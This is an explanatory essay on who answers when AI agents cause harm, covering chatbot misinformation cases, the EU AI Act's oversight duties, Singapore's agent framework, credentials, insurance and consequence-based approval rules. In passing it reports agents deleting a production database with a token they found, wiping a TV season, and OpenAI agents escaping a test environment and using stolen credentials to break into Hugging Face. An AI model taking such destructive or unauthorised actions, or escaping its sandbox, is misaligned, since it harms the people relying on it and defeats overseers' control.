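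Whether a company should be able to disown an agent that malfunctions is an old dispute. According to TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, a 1999 memorandum to the drafters proposed treating an agent's operations as its user's own acts, but with defences for lack of authority, malfunction, hijacking and "unpredictable operation". The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin take a stricter view. Contract law goes by a party's outward conduct, not its private intentions, so they argue that a company that uses an agent to make contracts can't plead ignorance of what the agent did.

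The stricter view seems better in the test-strip case. The supplier couldn't see what the company had told its agent, and a defence of unpredictable operation would let the company keep its good bargains and cancel the bad ones. If a criminal had hijacked the agent, however, the company could fairly say that the order wasn't its own, though a court might ask how the criminal got in. If the supplier were abroad, there would also be a question of which country's rules apply. Kern (2026) finds that cross-border trade needs more harmonised law on whether AI can bind a business.

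The best-known case of a chatbot giving wrong information involves Air Canada. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot said that a passenger who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket being issued. It linked to a page with the real policy, which didn't allow claims after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for about C$1,630, and the airline refused the refund.

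In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its information was wrong, that it had been careless in giving it, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money. The airline argued that the correct policy was on the linked page. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another, and awarded $650.88 in damages.

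The case is famous for the tribunal's summary of Air Canada's argument, that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was simply part of the website. The ruling is weaker authority than its fame suggests, because it comes from a small-claims tribunal and Air Canada defended itself badly. The airline gave no information about how the chatbot worked and failed to produce the contract terms it relied on.

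But the Munich Regional Court reached a similar conclusion in a higher-profile case on 9 June 2026, when it held Google directly liable for false statements in the AI summaries above its search results. The summaries had linked two local publishers to scams. According to Heaton's *You can't blame the AI* (2026), Google argued that users know AI makes mistakes and can check the sources. The court rejected this argument and treated the summaries as Google's own statements. American law is less settled. In July a court refused to dismiss a defamation suit against Google over its AI's false statements, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). That ruling only allows the case to continue.

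The man with the foot ulcer could sue the medical-supplies company for negligence on similar reasoning. He would argue that a careful company would have tested its agent on questions about wounds or made it refer them to a nurse. Causation might be the hard part. If he lost a toe, the company would blame his diabetes, and he would have to prove that a better answer would have saved the toe.

Consumer law can apply to the company without proof of an injury like his. American federal and state authorities can act against businesses that mislead customers, and Britain's CMA can fine a business for what its agent does. A disclaimer offers limited protection. The Future of Privacy Forum warns that courts may refuse to enforce terms that make the user responsible for all of an agent's mistakes.

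### What liability afterwards cannot do

Damages can't replace the patient's toe or bring back work that has been permanently deleted. An AI agent reportedly wiped a finished season of the Swedish television show *The Challenge* before its premiere, along with "hundreds of days" of production work, according to TechRadar's *AI agent reportedly wipes entire season of Swedish TV show before premiere*. Railway said it had restored PocketOS's data, but some rental firms had no record of bookings when customers arrived to collect their cars.

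The injured person also has to find out that something went wrong. Suppose the medical-supplies agent gave lower credit limits to clinics in poor neighbourhoods. Each clinic would see only its own limit and might never suspect a pattern. A person who had to approve the agent's credit rules in advance could compare all the clinics, but only if the company asked them to.

Many losses are too small to sue over. Moffatt, who had no lawyer, waited about 15 months from the first refund request for an award of $812.02, including interest and fees. Most people would give up. If an agent overcharges 50,000 customers by $10 each, the company gains $500,000, and probably no customer will sue individually, so getting the money back would depend on a regulator or a class action.

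A claimant also needs evidence. The law firm FBT Gibbons argues that if nobody can establish who acted, or whether the business authorised the agent to make the deal, it is hard even to start working out whether there was a contract. Logs of the agent's actions help, but the company usually holds them. A sign-off creates a record before the company has a reason to hide anything. Even a claimant who wins may not be paid, because a small company may have neither the money nor insurance that covers its agent's mistakes.

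The best argument for relying on liability is that it changes what companies do beforehand. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, warns that if faulty AI were an excuse, companies would have an incentive to replace writers, lawyers and doctors with software that absolves them of mistakes. Some evidence suggests that the threat of liability works. The Future of Privacy Forum finds that companies offering shopping agents add confirmation prompts and spending limits, partly because customers could otherwise cancel mistaken purchases. The prompts are in effect a human sign-off, though no law requires one.

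However, it has done so for purchases, where a customer notices a wrong charge and the seller loses the sale. The medical-supplies company has less reason to have a nurse check the agent's answers about wounds. If bad advice harms ten patients and only one connects the injury with the chat, the company will pay for one injury at most.

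## Proposals to close the gaps

Because liability leaves these gaps, lawmakers, regulators and professional bodies have suggested other controls. Most would apply in any industry, so they could cover the purchasing and programming that the industry-specific rules miss.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI that screens job applicants or assesses whether a person can repay a loan.

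Makers must design these systems so that people can oversee them in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to override the output and stop the system in a safe state.

The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists separate duties for the company using the system. The company must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, suspend its use if it seems to present a risk, and tell people when the system helps make decisions about them. A bank can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in EU financial law.

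Before selling a high-risk system, the maker must have it assessed and sign a declaration that the system complies with the Act. For most uses the maker does the assessment itself, and a substantial modification requires a new one. The declaration covers the system as a whole, and the Act rarely requires anyone to sign off on individual decisions. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, although the law can exempt police and border officials.

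For medical devices, the Act applies alongside device law, and makers follow that law's assessment procedure. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, lets the Commission limit an AI requirement where device law already gives equal protection. For aircraft, the Act applies mostly through aviation rules, which EASA is drafting. The amendment treats machinery the same way as aircraft.

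It also delayed the high-risk duties, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The duties for credit, hiring and other listed uses now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. A system already in use when its duties start is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A lender that installs a credit agent in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without these duties. If the supplier replaced the language model, the lender would probably argue that the design hadn't changed significantly, but a regulator might disagree.

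### Where agents fit in the Act

The European Commission thinks the AI Act's existing categories are enough for now. Its *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says that the Act's definitions cover agents, though agents are not a separate category, and describes the Commission's thinking as preliminary.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) go further. They treat programs that together serve a high-risk purpose as one system, so a lender can't avoid the high-risk classification by splitting a loan decision among five small agents. Adding a human reviewer doesn't remove the classification either, whereas under the FDA's approach, a clinician's ability to check the advice can take a program out of regulation altogether. The final European guidelines are due by the end of 2026, according to the European Partnership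 for Democracy's *Guidelines on High Risk Ai systems* (2026).

General-purpose agents are harder to classify. Suppose a company sells an office agent for "any task", and a customer uses it to assess loan applicants. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes the view that the user rather than the maker defines the purpose of such a tool. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, however, the agent would count as high-risk from the start if its maker presents it as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. An exclusion in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertisements show the agent assessing loans. If the maker does exclude such uses clearly, a customer who ignores the exclusion can take on the maker's duties. This division seems sensible, but it may lead makers to exclude all high-risk uses on paper without changing the agent they sell.

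Even on a broad reading, the list of high-risk uses leaves out much, including buying stock and writing website code. Under the draft, checking whether a health insurance claim is valid is not high-risk either, so a private European insurer could use a system like Cigna's PxDx without these duties.

*The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) objects that Article 14 relies on people being able to halt or reverse what a system does. An agent that has placed an order with another company may have no safe state to return to. The paper calls for the technical standards for high-risk AI to cover agents explicitly. One reply is that the Act already requires oversight to match a system's autonomy, so makers whose agents act too fast for anyone to stop might have to slow them down. But until the standards are ready, makers can only guess how much to slow them down.

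### Guidance written for agents

Singapore's framework was written for AI agents and applies to any organisation that deploys them, whether it built or bought them. MDDI advises these organisations to limit an agent's powers in advance, decide where a human must approve its actions, test the agent and control which services it can reach, and inform and train users.

The medical-supplies company could follow the framework by letting its agent order up to $5,000 of stock on its own, blocking it from the website's live code and requiring a manager to approve any contract longer than a month. A manager could then have stopped the test-strip deal. But the framework is voluntary, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

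The US standards agency NIST launched an initiative on AI agents on 17 February 2026. It began with consultations on agents' security and on their identity and authorisation, according to the National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). The results won't be binding, but the law firm Pillsbury notes that NIST's frameworks often influence what supervisors expect and buyers require.

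Careless companies can ignore guidance, but its defenders can argue that it is faster to introduce and revise than law. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), and the duties for credit will begin about six years later. Singapore can revise its framework whenever agents change, and is already writing guidelines for testing them. Two American banking groups also prefer guidance, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, BPI urge adoption of voluntary guidance for agentic AI use* (2026).

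### A named person for each agent

A law could require every company to name someone who answers for each agent it uses, as the British senior manager, Europe's Qualified Person and the compliance officer that European device makers must have answer for their areas. No single body has proposed all of this, but Singapore and the OCC already suggest naming owners, and NSPE wants licensing standards for people who oversee AI that affects public safety.

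The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI comes close for the companies that build the models. Under the code, they assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and independently checking the most serious risks (European Commission, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, 2026). They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. The code doesn't apply to a shop or clinic that only uses an agent.

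At the medical-supplies company, the operations manager might sign a statement before launch that she knows what the agent can do, has seen it tested and can stop it. She would sign again whenever somebody gave it a new power or the supplier replaced the model. The rule would apply to any business that uses an agent, so it would cover purchasing and programming. Signing again would keep her approval up to date with the system, as long as the supplier told her about the new model, but she still wouldn't see the agent's individual decisions.

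Executives could instead sign for all of a company's agents at once. Since 2002 the Sarbanes–Oxley Act has required the chief executive and chief financial officer of an American public company to certify each annual and quarterly report. They state that, as far as they know, the report contains no materially false statement, and that they have evaluated the company's internal controls. An executive who wilfully certifies a false report can face up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $5 million.

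An equivalent for agents might state that the company has a complete list of them, that each has an owner and a spending limit, and that somebody has tested the stop button in the past three months. Many companies probably have no such list, and an executive could hardly sign the statement until someone had made one.

Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone is a good reason to be wary of either version, because the operations manager could take the blame for a model she had no way to inspect. A reasonable-steps test like the British one would partly protect her. The law would also have to protect her if she switched the agent off against her boss's wishes, much as European law protects the device maker's compliance officer. Otherwise the company could name a junior employee who would sign anything.

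### Identity, registration and logs

A named owner is less useful if nobody can tell which agent acted or who authorised it. NIST's consultation on identity is meant to help with this. Pillsbury reports that the project will explore ways to authenticate agents and to define and control what they are allowed to do. It may lead to a demonstration that applies existing identity standards to agents.

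Such a system could work as follows:

1. An employee signs a mandate, such as "order from these six suppliers, up to $5,000 a week, until 31 March".
2. The company issues the agent its own digital credential, tied to the mandate.
3. The agent attaches the credential to each order.
4. The supplier's computer checks that the credential is genuine and covers the order, and otherwise refuses it.
5. Both companies log the order with a reference to the mandate, which leads back to the employee.

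Checking the agent's own credential might have saved PocketOS's database, which the coding agent deleted with a token it had found. The cloud provider would have refused the deletion if it had accepted only that credential and the credential had covered only the staging environment. The same check would help a seller that receives orders from customers' agents it can't inspect. A House exchange published by the Office of Rep. Bill Foster also raised concerns about authorisation for payments by agents.

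However, a log can prove that a manager authorised the agent to buy test strips without showing that 1,000 boxes a month was a sensible number. A busy employee may also sign a mandate to "buy whatever we need", and the name in the log would then mean almost nothing. Suppliers could refuse mandates with no limit or expiry date, but they have little reason to if they want the sale.

Registration would add a public record. The AI Act provides for an EU database of high-risk systems, and a public authority may not use a high-risk system that is missing from it. The July amendment still requires registration, with less paperwork, for systems that fall within a listed use but that their makers consider exempt. The database lists products, but one product might run as 100,000 agents. Registering each agent would be pointless if a company could start 500 and delete them within hours. It would be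 more practical to register the owner and the type of agent, and give each running copy a credential linked to that entry.

### Strict liability and compulsory insurance

Lawmakers could also leave approval to companies and make them pay whenever their agents do harm, even if nobody was careless. In October 2020 the European Parliament asked for a law along these lines. Anyone operating a high-risk AI system would have had to carry insurance and compensate people for injury or damage, up to a cap, regardless of fault.

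The Commission proposed a milder AI liability directive in September 2022. Victims would still have had to show fault, but courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that the fault had caused the harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement.

The EU's new product liability directive, due to apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers liable for defective software without proof of carelessness. It covers injury, property damage and the loss of private data, but not purely financial losses, the kind many agents are likely to cause.

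Compulsory insurance would help victims when the company responsible can't afford to pay damages. It might also prevent some harm, because an insurer could charge more for an agent that can delete backups, or refuse to cover it. Companies would have to answer the insurer's questions even if they had never heard of Singapore's framework.

Insurers may struggle to set a price, however, because they have little history to work from and one faulty update could affect thousands of customers at once. If 20,000 companies used the same model and each lost $50,000, the claims would total $1 billion. Governments could cap claims and cover the largest losses, though taxpayers would then bear part of the risk. Insurance also does not address harm that nobody discovers.

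Some American consumer advocates are more worried that companies will become less liable than they are now. The National Consumer Law Center (2026) told a House committee that immunity would encourage risky conduct and shift its cost to the people it hurts.

### Duties that depend on the consequences

The OCC's risk tiers, Singapore's advice on irreversible actions and the FDA's two axes all look at what software can do to people. A general law could do the same. Each company would sort its software's actions by how much harm they could cause and whether anyone could undo them, as in this simple version:

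| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| **Minor harm** | Log it (a small refund) | Limit the daily total (a small purchase) |
| **Serious harm** | Delay it so that someone can step in (a large transfer) | A person approves it first (deleting a live database) |

The same duties would then apply to a program that cuts credit limits, whether it was a scorecard, a fixed rule or an agent. Such a law would also reward safer design. If a cloud provider kept deleted data for a week, customers could easily undo a deletion, and their agents would no longer need approval to delete data.

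Companies would rate their own software, and those selling agents would be under pressure to rate severity too low, as Boeing did for an unwanted activation of MCAS. Small actions can also add up across many customers. Regulators could set some ratings themselves and consider daily totals as well as single actions, but they would need staff who understood how companies use agents.

### One credit decision under three proposals

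Suppose a Dutch lender's agent reviews a self-employed physiotherapist's request for a higher credit limit. Her bank statements for the past three months show €9,000 in earnings and a one-off tax refund of €9,000. The agent counts the refund as regular income, so it calculates that she earns €6,000 a month instead of €3,000. It raises her limit from €20,000 to €50,000. She spends the extra €30,000 on equipment and then can't keep up with the repayments.

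| Proposal | Before the increase | Does anyone have to look at her case? | Who answers afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, once its duties apply | The maker declares that the system complies, and the lender assigns someone to oversee it | No | The maker or the lender |
| Named person | The head of lending signs for the agent | No | The lender, and the head of lending if she failed to take reasonable steps |
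| Duties based on consequences | An employee approves the increase | Yes | The lender |

Under the AI Act, the lender would have to tell the borrower that it had used AI. European data protection law also lets people ask for human intervention in some fully automated decisions, but a borrower who is pleased with her new credit limit has no reason to ask.

The head of lending might have caught the mistake before launch by testing the agent on people with irregular incomes, which would have protected every such borrower at once. If she hadn't thought of this test, her signature would not have helped the physiotherapist.

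The third proposal is for the lender to hold back any limit increase above €10,000 for a day while an employee reads the statements, because it can lower the limit again only until the physiotherapist spends the money. If the lender receives 2,000 requests a day and 5% are above that threshold, 100 need a review. At 15 minutes each, the reviews would take 25 hours a day, or about four employees' work. The employees would probably do better if they worked out the income before seeing the agent's figure.

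If the borrower were a company that runs a clinic, the AI Act's row in the table would no longer apply. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, an agent that assesses only companies isn't high-risk, even if it also checks the finances of an owner who is backing the loan. The other two proposals would work as before. The product liability directive wouldn't help either borrower, because their losses are purely financial.

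### The attorneys general and the case against new sign-offs

In a letter dated 23 September 2026, 26 state and territorial attorneys general urged Congress to regulate AI immediately. *Connecticut and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI* (Connecticut Daily Intel, 2026) reports that New York's Letitia James led the group, which included a Republican. *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (Illinois Attorney General, 2026) describes the July incident that the group cited first, in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models.

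The attorneys general made five demands:

- federal oversight of safety testing, led by experts;
- government-led responses to incidents, with public findings;
- experienced leaders who can make critical safety decisions "unburdened by profit maximization";
- international cooperation to pace AI and prevent harmful superintelligence;
- freedom for states to keep their own AI laws and enforce federal protections.

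The first demand could close the gap for agents that are still being tested. The third resembles the proposal for a named person, but it is hard to see how a company's own employee could be free of its need for profit. None of the demands would require the medical-supplies company to have anyone approve its agent.

Bankers disagree with the attorneys general about state regulation. The American Bankers Association wants a single risk-based federal framework for AI in finance that would override state laws, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *ABA urges federal regulation of AI, level playing field for financial services* (2026). A bank that operates in 30 states understandably wants one set of rules. But if Congress overrode state laws and imposed only weak duties of its own, borrowers could have less protection than they do now.

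A more basic objection is that new sign-offs would take a lot of work and catch few problems. Suppose a company has 200 agents and spends two working days certifying each one, four times a year as the models change. That is 1,600 days of work, or about seven full-time employees. If those employees mostly copy the previous form, the public gains nothing, and the company has a signed document to show a court. The example of Cigna's doctors and the experiments on automation bias suggest this fear is realistic.

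The objection is strongest against approving every action and weaker against checking once what an agent can do. At PocketOS, an hour spent checking which credentials the agent could reach, and whether the backups would survive a deletion, might have prevented the loss. Lawmakers could also test any new sign-off requirement by starting with a few irreversible actions, planting errors for the signers to find, and dropping the requirement wherever the signers kept missing them.
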